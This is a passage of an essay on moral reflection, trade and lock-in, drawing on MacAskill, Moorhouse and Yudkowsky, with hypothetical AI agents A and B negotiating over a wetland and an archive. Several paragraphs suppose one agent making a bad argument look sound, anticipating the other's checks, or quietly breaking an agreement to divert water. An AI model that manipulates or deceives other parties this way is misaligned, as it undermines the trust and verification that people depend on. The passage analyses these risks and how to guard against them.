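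The calculation changes if A wants whatever is best, and wants the wetland restored only because it believes that is best. MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish this from wanting a particular thing that you believe is best. If A wants whatever is best, it could be glad to lose an argument, as Fred would be glad to learn which box has the diamond. But A should be glad only if the argument is sound, and a more skilful partner may be able to make a bad argument look sound.

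Some ideas may spread for reasons unrelated to their truth. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine ideas so catchy that anyone who considers them is likely to adopt them, and which then discourage any further change of mind. A society could adopt such a view and never abandon it, even if its members all began by sincerely looking for the truth.

Yudkowsky suggests that people who want to act on behalf of a friend, Fred, should treat his disagreement as final once he has heard the argument. This rule is a good safeguard against people who claim to know what Fred really wants, but it doesn't protect him if a bad argument has already convinced him.

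Unlike a person, an AI agent such as A could test B's arguments by making several copies of itself and letting each hear them in a different order. If only half of the copies changed their minds, A would have good reason to suspect that the order had influenced the result. If all of them did, A could be more confident that it hadn't been tricked, but not certain, because a good enough trick would work in any order. Hearing from an adviser with nothing to gain from either project would also help.

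None of these safeguards does much if one agent is far more capable than the other, because the more capable agent could predict the test and prepare for it. The weaker agent might then do better to discuss only facts it can check and settle the rest by trade. It would miss some good arguments, but it would know which values to judge the deal by.

### Reflecting while rivals act

Deliberation takes time, and agents who deliberate may lose control to others who don't. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an early "lock-in", in which some decision makes the best futures impossible before anyone has worked out what they are. Competition could also determine the future without anyone deciding it, if the groups with the most offspring or the fastest-growing wealth take over. This could happen even if nearly everyone shares the same moral view and would have chosen a different future.

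People with generous values might gain influence over time. Someone who cares about future generations has more reason to save, and savings grow, so over a long enough period patient people could come to own most of the world. MacAskill and Moorhouse see two weaknesses in this argument. People can be patient for selfish or mistaken reasons, and the important decisions may come before patient people have built up much wealth.

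Agents who want more time to reflect could trade for it. A and B might agree that neither will touch a disputed water supply until they have finished talking. Both could benefit without sharing any values, since each may prefer a delay to a fight. But this agreement has the same problem as the full swap. If A quietly diverts the water while B reflects, A gains and B loses, so they need a way to check that both are keeping the agreement.

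A pause can also favor one side. If the wetland may dry out while the agents talk but the archive is safe for another century, B has a reason to prolong the discussion by raising new questions. A fair agreement would have to protect the wetland in the meantime, or set a date after which the agents fall back on an ordinary trade.

When they can't wait, they can at least prefer reversible decisions. Yudkowsky uses this argument to explain why his machine wouldn't grant each person's wishes separately. Humanity acting together could later choose such an arrangement, but people living under it couldn't change its basic rules together. He admits that if libertarians are right, a collective starting point is a moral mistake, because it lets some people overrule others. He would still start there because he isn't sure they are right.
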